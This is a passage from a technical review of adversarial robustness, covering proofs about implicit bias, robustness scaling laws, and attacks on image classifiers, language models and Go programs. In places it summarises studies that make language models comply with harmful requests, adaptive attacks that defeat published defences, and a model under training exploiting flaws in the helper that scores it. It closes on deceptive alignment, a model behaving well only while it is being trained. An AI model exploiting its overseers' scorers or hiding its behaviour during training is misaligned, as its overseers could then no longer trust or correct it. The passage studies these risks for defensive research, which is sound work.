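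### When hardness protects the defender

Adversaries have limited computing power too. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that a classifier can be safe from every efficient attacker even though damaging perturbations exist.

The construction uses digital signatures. A private key produces a short signature for a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but no efficient algorithm can forge a signature for a new message. The construction starts from any task with a classifier that is accurate but easy to fool. It generates a fresh pair of keys for each input $x$, and attaches the signature of $x$ and an error-corrected copy of the public key. The new classifier checks the signature, then answers as the old classifier would if it is valid and reports tampering if it is not.

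An attacker who changes $x$ needs a new signature, which no efficient algorithm can forge. The attacker can't get around this by substituting their own public key, because the code makes any two encoded keys differ in a constant share of their bits, more than the attacker may change. An attacker with unlimited time can find a valid signature by exhaustive search, and the signature is short enough to replace. So if the old classifier was wrong on 1% of unperturbed inputs and an attacker could fool it on 90%, efficient attackers now succeed on about 1% and unlimited ones still succeed on 90%.

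The classifier in this construction may refuse to answer, which doesn't work for a car that has to react to a traffic sign. In a second construction, the classifier always gives one of two labels. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, but attackers with unlimited computing power can make it wrong about half the time.

Garg and colleagues also applied their signatures to a task whose robust classifiers are hard to learn, such as one of the tasks built by Degwekar and colleagues. For the resulting task, no efficient learner can produce a classifier that withstands computationally unlimited attackers, but some classifier withstands every efficient attacker. Failing to train a classifier that withstands unlimited attackers therefore need not matter in practice for such a task.

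This protection, like the gap in learning, implies that computationally hard problems exist. If efficient attackers do worse than attackers with unlimited computation against some classifier, and an efficient program can generate the inputs, then an efficient program can also generate logical formulas that almost certainly have solutions, but whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find.

It is an open question whether anything similar can protect image classifiers. In the construction, whoever produces the data signs it, and training contributes nothing to the signature. The signature proves only that nobody altered the input after signing. If someone put a misleading sticker on a traffic sign, a camera working as intended would still sign the photograph, and the classifier would accept it.

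## Proofs about where gradient descent ends up and how long it takes

Gradient descent can miss a robust classifier that another efficient method would find, just as it fails on clean parity. For some simple networks, theorists have proved which classifier gradient descent approaches and, in a few cases, how long it takes.

### What training does after it fits the data

A network with many weights can usually fit its training examples in many ways. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to arrive at some of these solutions rather than others.

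The simplest case is a linear classifier with output $w\cdot x$. Its margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if some linear classifier fits the data, gradient descent turns $w$ towards the direction with the largest margin (recounted in Wang, Min and Wu, 2023, *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling*).

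This happens because of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Let $q$ be the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$. Common losses shrink like $e^{-q}$ as $q$ grows, so an example with $q=5$ contributes about 150 times as much as one with $q=10$. The examples closest to the boundary therefore dominate the gradient, and each step mostly moves the boundary away from them. The loss never reaches zero, so this continues throughout training. For a linear classifier, this improves robustness because the margin is the length of the shortest perturbation that moves a training example across the boundary.

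Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. Two-layer networks of ReLU neurons have this property. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, its bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights $\theta$ of such a network grow without limit, and their direction approaches a point that satisfies the optimality conditions of this problem:

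$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\geq 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $\Phi(\theta;x_i)$ is the network's output on training example $x_i$, and $y_i$ is that example's label. The solution is the shortest weight vector for which the output on every training example has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. A point can satisfy the optimality conditions, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, without being the best solution. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) lists later extensions to optimisers such as Adam and to a broader family of networks with biases and residual connections.

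This margin is a property of the weights, but how far an adversary must move an input to change its classification also depends on how steeply the output changes as the input moves. In a linear classifier that steepness is the length of $w$, so short weights and robustness go together, but in a network they can conflict.

### Clustered data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved that generalization and robustness conflict in ReLU networks trained by gradient flow when the data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Every cluster centre has length $\sqrt d$, the centres are nearly perpendicular to one another, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. Inputs scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate.

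A robust network for this task has one neuron per cluster. The neuron for a centre $\mu$ has weights $4\mu/d$ and bias $-2$, so its sum is 2 at its own centre and about $-2$ at the others, where it stays off. Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and there are 100 clusters, half in each class, with exactly perpendicular centres. Each centre is then 100 from the origin and 141 from every other centre. At a centre only one neuron is on, and an adversary has to move the input at least 50 to switch it off. For inputs scattered around the centres, the theorem guarantees robustness to perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$ with high probability.

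Another network, which also labels unperturbed inputs correctly, uses one neuron per class, with weights proportional to the sum of that class's centres. If its output is 1 at a centre, an adversary can take one step of length 1 along each of the 100 centre directions, away from the centres of the correct class and towards those of the other. Each step lowers the output by 0.01, so all 100 reduce it to 0. Because the steps are perpendicular, the total distance is $\sqrt{100}$, or 10.

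The problem in weight space strongly favours the averaging network. If we scale both networks to output 1 at every centre and balance the weights between the layers, $\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is about 100 for the robust network and 0.14 for the averaging one. Nearly all the difference comes from the biases that keep the robust network's neurons off and the output weights that balance them.

Training may approach a KKT point that is not the shortest solution, so that comparison is not a proof. Frei and colleagues therefore proved that every KKT point is fragile. The KKT conditions make each neuron's weights a weighted sum of training inputs. All the clusters contribute similar amounts, so the output depends on all the centre directions at once, as in the averaging network. If each class has at least a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes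 the label of nearly every fresh input. The robust network withstands perturbations $\sqrt k$ times as long, up to a constant factor. The theorem holds for any width, so adding neurons does not help. The same perturbation, apart from its sign, works on nearly all inputs and on every network that training could approach.

This extended a theorem in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) about individual training points that are nearly perpendicular. For around $d$ such points with inner products bounded by a constant, a robust network withstands perturbations on the order of $\sqrt d$, but a perturbation whose length does not grow with $d$ changes the trained network's labels. The theorem covers only training examples and requires fewer of them than there are dimensions. In experiments with much larger datasets, Vardi and colleagues found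 that the same perturbation still changed almost all the labels.

Both theorems describe where gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, ends up after infinite time. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same failure occurs in finite time with ordinary steps. It proves that every neuron in a two-layer network that starts from small random weights comes close to the average of its class's centres. With step size $\eta$, this takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps, and the neurons stay close to the average for a number of steps roughly exponential in $\sqrt k$. The proof assumes that $d$ is at least on the order of $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters is 10 billion dimensions. In the paper's simulations, however, the averages also appeared with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

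### Finer labels and a different activation

Li and colleagues also proved that the failure disappears with more detailed labels that identify each training example's cluster. When the network learns to predict these labels, each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre. Adding up the predicted cluster probabilities within each class then gives a classifier that withstands perturbations on the order of $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

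The labels alone do not guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues describe a network that predicts the cluster names accurately but is fragile, because each neuron combines its own centre with the sum of its class's centres. Gradient descent does not produce that network, so its implicit bias helps here.

To test the idea on photographs, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They trained one network on the two group labels and another on the original ten, then measured how accurately each identified an image's group under attack. The network trained on ten labels was more robust. The same was true when the task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that averaging caused the original weakness, because a network trained on ten labels also has more information to learn from.

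Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the original labels and changed the activation, the function that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output. They raised the ReLU output to a power $p$ and divided it by the length of the neuron's weight vector raised to the power $p-1$. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the usual output by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the weights, so a neuron responds weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

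The change affects which way neurons turn early in training, while the weights are still small. Their equations imply that a neuron moves roughly in the direction that increases the sum of $\cos^p$ over the centres in its class. For example, if a class has nine perpendicular centres, a neuron pointing at one of them has a sum of 1 for any $p$. A neuron pointing at their average has a cosine of $\tfrac13$ with each centre. Its sum is $9\times\tfrac13=3$ for the ordinary ReLU ($p=1$), but $9\times\tfrac1{27}=\tfrac13$ for $p=3$. The ordinary neuron therefore tends towards the average, and the modified one towards a single centre. At $p=2$ the two sums are equal.

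If we rescale the inputs so that each centre has length 1, the averaging classifier fails at a perturbation of about $1/\sqrt k$. The classifier with one centre per neuron withstands perturbations of up to nearly 0.71, half the distance between two centres, and no classifier can do better. In 2024 Min and Vidal proved these figures for classifiers they wrote down, and only conjectured that training would find them. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves the conjecture for the robust classifier when $p>2$. The proof assumes gradient flow, a squared loss, tight clusters and small starting weights that already lean clearly towards particular centres. Random starting weights do not meet this last condition, but training from them still reached the robust classifier in the paper's experiments.

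Activation mattered more than depth in an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier were all fragile, while a two-layer network with $p=3$ was nearly optimal. Raising $p$ also improved robustness on real data, including handwritten digits labelled only as odd or even. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theorem does not fully explain that improvement.

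### Two neurons and two data points

Even when implicit bias leads towards the most robust solution, training may approach it very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved this for a network with a single number as its input:

$$\Phi(x) = [w_1x+b_1]_+ - [w_2x+b_2]_+ ,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. There are two training examples, $x=-1$ with label $-1$ and $x=1$ with label $+1$. The best boundary is at 0, which gives a margin of 1. A boundary at $x^\star$ gives a margin of $1-|x^\star|$, so $|x^\star|$ is the distance to the optimal margin.

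Once the network classifies both points correctly, each neuron comes to respond to only one of them. The boundary is then eventually at

$$x^\star = \frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero, so the boundary can approach 0 only as the denominator grows. Each update is proportional to $e^{-q}$, so the updates shrink as the weights grow, and after $t$ steps the denominator has grown only in proportion to $\ln t$. The distance to the optimal margin therefore shrinks like $1/\ln t$.

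Take $w_1=3$, $w_2=-1$, both biases zero and a step size of 0.1. The numerator approaches 1, and after many steps the denominator is about $\ln(0.1t)+2$, which is close to $\ln t$. The boundary starts at exactly 0, but the second neuron has a smaller output on its point and so receives larger updates. This moves the boundary to about 0.14 after 500 steps. It then begins to return:

| Steps | Distance to the optimal margin |
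|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.111 |
| 100 million | 0.055 |
| $10^{16}$ | 0.027 |

Each halving requires squaring the number of steps, because $\ln(t^2) = 2\ln t$. Reaching a distance of 0.01 would take more than $10^{43}$ steps.

However, only the last part of the approach to the best possible margin is slow. After 10,000 steps, the network in this example already has 89% of that margin, so it is far from fragile. Smorodinsky and colleagues also proved a finite-time bound that holds for a range of starting weights. With a step size of 0.1, it guarantees that the margin is within about 1.5% of optimal after 10,000 steps.

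They also simulated 10,000 runs from standard random weights. The network learned to classify both points in 2,368 of them, and all of these runs reached the state in which the numerator is nearly constant. According to their formula, the constant is above 1 in about 10% of successful runs, and its median is about 0.38. A typical run therefore comes closer to the optimum than the example does but improves at the same slow rate.

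### Larger networks and faster optimisers

Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow dynamics could arise in a small part of them. They do not prove this, and they simulated only the two-neuron network. Some support comes from linear models, for which Wang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the data, the direction of $w$ approaches its limit no faster than $1/\ln t$ in any number of dimensions.

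A slow pair of neurons inside a larger network matters only if it determines where the boundary lies. The slow rate also depends on the loss. Under a squared loss, the target outputs are finite, so the weights can stop growing. Min and Vidal's 2025 theorem shows that gradient flow brings networks with many neurons close to the best possible robustness in a time that grows only logarithmically with the tightness of the clusters. Larger networks are therefore not always slow to train, although the theorem changes the activation as well as the loss and does not guarantee exact optimality. For ordinary ReLU networks on clustered data, the main obstacle is that the solution they approach is fragile, rather than how fast they approach it.

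For linear models, other optimisers avoid the logarithmic rate. Normalised gradient descent divides each gradient by the current loss, which stops the steps from shrinking, and the gap between its margin and the optimal margin falls at least as fast as $1/t$. In *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021) reached roughly $1/t^2$ by using momentum, which carries part of earlier steps forward.

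Wang and colleagues achieved an exponential rate by periodically lengthening $w$. This moves $w$ to a region where the gradient turns it more strongly towards the best direction, and it leaves the classifier's labels unchanged because they depend only on the direction of $w$. If we ignore constant factors, getting within a distance of 0.01 of the best direction takes about $10^{43}$ steps at a rate of $1/\ln t$, 100 at $1/t$, 10 at $1/t^2$ and 5 at $e^{-t}$.

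Normalising the gradient also works in the two-neuron example. The denominator then grows by 0.1 at every step, and the distance falls to 0.01 after about 960 steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps could overshoot in other networks or switch neurons off permanently, and that the faster methods may not share gradient descent's implicit bias. Wang and colleagues tried their method on a deep network for CIFAR-10. It improved accuracy on new images, but they did not report the network's robustness.

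These failures are all specific to particular combinations of network, loss, labels and optimiser. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, nearest-neighbour classification withstands perturbations on the order of $\sqrt d$, so the clustered task belongs to World 5 and is not computationally hard. By contrast, a statistical query lower bound applies to every learner that relies on averages, whatever its architecture, loss or optimiser, and the cryptographic results apply to every efficient algorithm.

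The proven remedies for fragility rely on knowing something about the data. Finer labels require someone to identify the clusters, and the proof for the modified activation assumes that the centres are perpendicular. For photographs, there is no comparable theorem showing that a particular change would make ordinary training robust.

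## Measurements of how robustness grows with compute

For real photographs, researchers have had to rely on measurement. They train networks of different sizes to withstand attacks, record how often attacks still succeed, and fit curves that relate that rate to the amount of computation used.

### The cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst allowed perturbation of each training example:

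$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Bigl[\,\max_{\lVert z\rVert_\infty\leq\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,x+z,\,y)\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $L(\theta; x+z, y)$ is its loss on the perturbed input $x+z$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets an adversary change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

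Nobody has a feasible way to compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. For each batch of images, training typically takes ten gradient steps that change the pixels to raise the loss, then one that changes the weights to lower it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculated how much computation this requires. An ordinary update takes about as much computation as running the network three times. The ten attack steps take about 20 runs, processing the unperturbed images takes one more, and the final update takes six because it uses both versions of every image. The total is 27 runs, nine times as many as an ordinary update.

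Adversarial training needs less compute when it uses fewer attack steps, but it sometimes fails abruptly and leaves the network with little robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a low-compute method that fails in about half of its runs, and a safeguard that prevented the failure in all four runs that used it. With the safeguard, a small network reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about half a percentage point more than the best earlier low-compute method. A method with more attack steps still did better, but it used several times as much compute.

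Robust accuracy here means the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under a standard set of attacks. The true figure may be lower, because other attacks could fool the network on more images.

### Evidence that robust image classifiers exist

There are two reasons to think that some classifier can withstand these perturbations, and therefore that low robust accuracy needs further explanation. People still recognise most attacked images, and Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that images of different classes in standard datasets lie far apart compared with the perturbations an adversary may use.

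Suppose any two images of different classes in a dataset differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ in at least one colour value. If a perturbation changes each colour value by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbed image is closer to its original than to any image of another class. A rule that gives every input the label of the nearest image in the dataset therefore correctly labels every perturbed image from that dataset.

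But this rule requires every label in advance, including those of the test images. It could easily misclassify a new photograph even without an adversary, because the photograph with the most similar pixels often belongs to a different class. The separation between classes therefore proves that accuracy and robustness are compatible on these images, but not that some compact rule achieves both on new ones.

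Human vision works on new images, but the comparison is biased in people's favor because attackers compute perturbations from the inner workings of the network they are attacking, and nobody can do the same with a brain. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which perturbations designed to fool a robust network also fooled people more often than those designed to fool an ordinary one.

### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

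Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training had fallen short only because people had used too little compute. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights. Since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, they used up to 100 million synthetic ones from image generators. They also varied the quality of these images, which they measured by a standard statistical distance $F$ between synthetic and real images. $F$ is zero for a perfect match, and their best generator scored 1.65.

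From more than 200 training runs they derived formulas for the loss under attack. With the fitted constants, the main one is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} \;+\; \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} \;+\; 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. The third remains however large both become, and only better images reduce it. Another fitted rule converts the loss into robust accuracy.

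Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. Training it took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. For these values and $F=1.65$, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 74%. The network's actual score was 73.71%, about three points above the previous record. The conversion rule uses a slightly weaker attack, on which networks score about a point higher.

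Some of the improvement came from using computation more efficiently. The network that held the previous record, at 70.69%, was too large and was trained on too few images. A network less than a third of its size scored 71.59% with the same amount of computation.

The formula predicts slow progress from there. If the network and the dataset grow together, halving the first two terms takes about 370 times as much computation. With synthetic images of the same quality, ten times the computation would raise robust accuracy to about 76%, a hundred times would raise it to about 78%, and no amount would raise it above 84%. Perfect synthetic images would raise that limit to about 90%, which is also the paper's estimate of human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips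 of the time.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling of 90% makes more sense if some attacked images no longer show their original subject. To check this, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network had got wrong. On average they named the original class for about 64% of them. If we assume they would have recognised all the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. They did much better on the unperturbed versions of the same photographs, so the perturbations caused many of their mistakes.

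One person's mistake doesn't prove that an image no longer shows its original class, so the team used a stricter test. It counted an image as valid if one person recognised the original class with high confidence, or if two of the four judges (three people and the AI model GPT-4) named it. By this test, 727 images, or 7% of the test set, no longer fit their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one picture of a horse had come to look like a dog.

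Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The standard benchmark therefore overstates the gap between networks and humans, but a gap of about 17 points remains.

The agreement between the formula's ceiling and the human score is weaker evidence than it seems. All three judges belonged to the research team, and the images they saw were perturbed to fool one network. Attacks on another network would spoil different images. The human score also does not limit every classifier. The nearest-image rule returns the original label even when the picture now looks like something else, so the ceiling would apply only to classifiers that judge images roughly as people do.

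### The record since 2024

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. The best CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, only 1.6 points higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' result. It is their network modified using the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. According to the scaling formula, achieving the same gain by training alone would take about four times as much computation.

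The forecast of slow progress fits this record, but the record doesn't test the formula at larger scale because the gain came from a new method. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison at this perturbation limit dates from after 2024, so a better network may exist that the leaderboard does not list.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. The leading robust network labels 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. Bunzel could compare 41 robust networks with ordinary networks of exactly the same design, and the robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate.

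### Language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of language models with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters (weights). Most of the models classified text, for example deciding whether an email was spam. The attacker could add a short piece of text to the input. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that the model handled correctly at first and got wrong after the attack.

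Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to below 20% for one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, the success rate was higher for a model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that involved picking the longer of two words.

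Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, each of which used 1,000 examples. Further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones, but each round took more computation, and so did their training in total.

Attackers can also use more computation. For every model size that Howe and colleagues tested, the attack success rate rose when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. An attacker could hold the success rate at 2% while increasing computation more slowly than the defender. If, for instance, the necessary attack computation grew as the 0.7th power of the defence computation, a defender who used 1,000 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only about 126 times as much.

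This comparison concerns rates of growth, but the absolute amounts of compute also matter. A defender trains the model once, while these attackers must spend compute on every input. Attacks also required more compute as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model will take more compute than defending it, though only at sizes beyond those they tested.

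*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed data from Howe and colleagues to measure how the computation needed for a fixed level of protection grows with model size. On the spam task, the computation needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and the 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. The computation for the original training grew in proportion to $N$, because all the models were trained on the same amount of text. Larger models therefore needed more computation to defend, as Howe and colleagues found, but this was a smaller share of their original training computation, falling from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

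The exponent may be too low. The smallest models went through up to 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and the training attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models, which probably inflated their compute use. Among the four smallest models, which all followed the same schedule, Canale could not distinguish the exponent from either 0 or 0.8. Weak evidence also suggested that compute use rises faster at larger sizes.

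The result also depends on which attack the models face during training. After training against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the stronger one. Howe and colleagues similarly found that, whatever their size, models trained with the attacker's text at the end of the input did not become reliably robust when it came at the beginning. Developers rarely know how someone will attack a model, so the compute needed to resist a known attack is a poor guide to the compute needed to resist all attacks.

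### Longer reasoning and the price of an attack

A model can also use more computation when it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Zaremba and colleagues, who found earlier that year that longer reasoning made a model more resistant to many text attacks. The success rate approached zero for several kinds of attack. Longer reasoning helped much less against images that attackers had perturbed, where the success rate fell only from 46% to 39% and then levelled off.

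McDonald and colleagues proposed that reasoning can help a model follow its instructions only if the model still understands the attacked input. They tested this on three versions of a model that answers questions about images, each with a different amount of adversarial training. They instructed each version to ignore any text in the picture, while an attacker altered the picture to make the model repeat that text. The instruction made the most robust version much harder to attack, but it did not help the version without adversarial training, where the attack succeeded within 300 steps. In a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, longer reasoning added little robustness until they adversarially trained the part that processes images. Computation at the time of use therefore seems to supplement robustness from training more than replace it.

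An attack success rate does not measure how much effort the attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measured the computation an attacker needs to make a model comply with half of a set of harmful requests. It compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Attack | Cost at 0.5 billion parameters | Cost at 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
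| Expensive | 20 trillion operations | 400 trillion operations | 20-fold |
| Cheap | 8.2 trillion operations | 22.8 trillion operations | 2.8-fold |

Most of the 20-fold increase comes from the larger model's size. It has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the high-compute attack takes about 14 times as much computation, and the attacker needed only slightly more steps. The low-compute attack still took little computation, and with ten attempts per request it succeeded 94% of the time even on the larger model. That attack needed 22.8 trillion operations. By a standard estimate, training the larger model took more than 30 billion times as many.

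Safety training did not always increase the compute an attacker needed. For one model with 4 billion parameters, it increased the compute needed for the lower-compute attack from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. But the higher-compute attack, which had never reached a 50% success rate against the original model, reached it against the safety-trained version with 189 trillion operations. The compute needed to attack the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold between kinds of harmful request.

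The attacks behind all these figures were not tailored to the model's defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences and broke through more than 90% of the time. The defences' developers had reported failure rates near zero.

### Go, where an unbeatable strategy exists

Human vision suggests that a highly robust classifier for photographs exists, but an unbeatable strategy for the board game Go provably exists. A classical theorem, usually credited to Ernst Zermelo, shows that in any finite two-player game without chance or hidden information, either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Go is finite under rules that forbid repeating a position, so at least one side has a strategy that no opponent can beat.

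The theorem does not imply that anyone could feasibly compute that strategy, so by itself it is compatible with World 2, where robust solutions exist but take too long to run. But stopping the best-known attacks on Go programs does not require perfect play. These attacks trick the program into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, and beginners can easily learn to avoid this.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the attack against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version that played far better than any human.

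KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that arise in the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. The defended program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training against the defended program, the attacker won 92% of games. That training took 8% as much computation as the defence. More search did not remove the weakness either. A retrained attacker won 56% of games against a later version of KataGo that took 65,536 search steps per move, although KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64.

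The second defence trained the program and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final program could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, then beat it in 81% of games at 512 search steps per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which lost to the same kind of attack.

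A shortage of data is unlikely to explain these failures, since a Go program can generate as many games as it needs and the rules determine who won. The games may lack variety, however. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training a program against copies of itself does little to encourage it to explore unusual positions. A computational gap is also unlikely to explain this weakness, because people learn the correct response easily. The training method is a more plausible cause.

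The defences did make attacks somewhat harder. The 2022 paper found that each gain in win rate took more computation against a defended program, and suggested that much more adversarial training might make attacks infeasible. Tseng and colleagues likewise found their nine-round program harder to beat than the original when it searched deeply. Neither result shows how much training would be enough.

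### What a scaling curve can show

A scaling curve describes one training method. Within the measured range, a developer can use it to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more data, as Bartoldson and colleagues did. Its predictions beyond that range are much less certain.

The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations is a long extrapolation, since it is about 700 million times the computation that Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used. The ceiling is also partly a consequence of the formula they chose. They fitted two other formulas to their data, one of which has no ceiling. For one set of synthetic images, that formula predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, whereas the two formulas with ceilings predict 0.61 and 0.63. By the paper's conversion rule, these losses correspond to robust accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%.

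Slow progress has at least three possible explanations, which can all produce the same curve. The task may have a computational gap. There may be too little data, as Prach and Lampert suspect for CIFAR-10. Or the algorithm may be poor, in which case a better one would change the curve. On the clustered data that Frei and colleagues studied, for example, a plot of robustness against network size would look discouraging because of implicit bias, even though a simpler method succeeds.

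The generators that made the synthetic CIFAR-10 images learned mainly from the dataset's own 50,000 training images, so the synthetic images contain little new information about the classes. Training on them nevertheless helped raise robust accuracy from 47% in 2018 to 74%. The original images must therefore have contained much of the information needed for this improvement, and earlier methods failed to extract it. So a shortage of data cannot have been the only obstacle in 2018, although it may be the main one now.

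The shape of the curve doesn't show whether there is a computational gap either. A brute-force search for a noisy parity makes no visible progress until it finds the parity, so a single hidden pattern would produce a flat line followed by a jump. The CIFAR-10 curves rise smoothly, but they could also do so if robust classification depended on many hidden patterns of varying difficulty, because training would find them one after another.

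Most scaling studies also keep the problem fixed and vary the budget, whereas theorists define hardness by how the required compute grows with the size of the problem. To find evidence of exponential growth, researchers would have to fix a level of robustness and measure how much compute it takes to reach it as the number of pixels or classes increases. Bunzel's figures allow only a crude comparison. With the same perturbation limit, the networks on the leaderboard average 53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes. Ordinary accuracy also falls, from 87% to 67%. Two datasets are too few to distinguish polynomial growth from exponential.

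In the main formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, the computation required grows polynomially but steeply. Cutting the reducible part of the loss by a factor of $k$ takes about $k^{8.5}$ times as much computation, so a tenfold cut would take about 300 million times as much.

### Planning for models that stay vulnerable

If nobody can tell from the curves whether models will become robust in time, one response is to design safety methods that do not depend on robustness. Researchers at FAR AI, the safety organisation that produced the study by Tseng and colleagues, argued for this after the first Go results. They were concerned about methods that use one AI system to help train or check another. For example, developers often train a helper model to score a main model's answers and then train the main model to earn high scores.

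In that arrangement, training acts as the adversary because it rewards any answer that gets a high score, including answers that exploit a mistake in the helper. This can happen even if the main model has no intention to deceive. The FAR AI researchers judged the danger greatest when the helper's output directly shapes the main model. They considered it smaller when the main model only imitates examples, or when the helper only inspects the finished model, because training then selects less strongly for exploiting the helper's mistakes. Some selection remains even with inspection, since developers may adjust and retrain a model until it passes.

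They therefore recommended more work on methods that remain safe when the helper has exploitable flaws. They pointed out that a decade of robustness research had produced modest results, while few people were working on tolerating such flaws. They accepted that robustness might still be attainable, since a new idea might solve the problem and the economic importance of advanced AI might bring far more money to it.

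The later measurements support their premise for the systems tested so far. In Go, attackers found a new exploit using a few per cent of the defender's computation, even after nine rounds of defence. The language-model results are more mixed, because defence needed less compute relative to the original training as models grew. But those models were tested against an attack that had been used in their training, whereas a model in training can exploit its helper in ways that nobody anticipated.

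## Proofs about detecting hidden behaviour in a trained model

A helper that inspects a finished model is useful only if it can find the faults that matter, some of which may appear only on rare inputs. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, points out that current training methods are good at improving a model's average behaviour but give no good guarantee about its worst behaviour. A model might detect whether it is in training, behave well while it is, and stop cooperating afterwards, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

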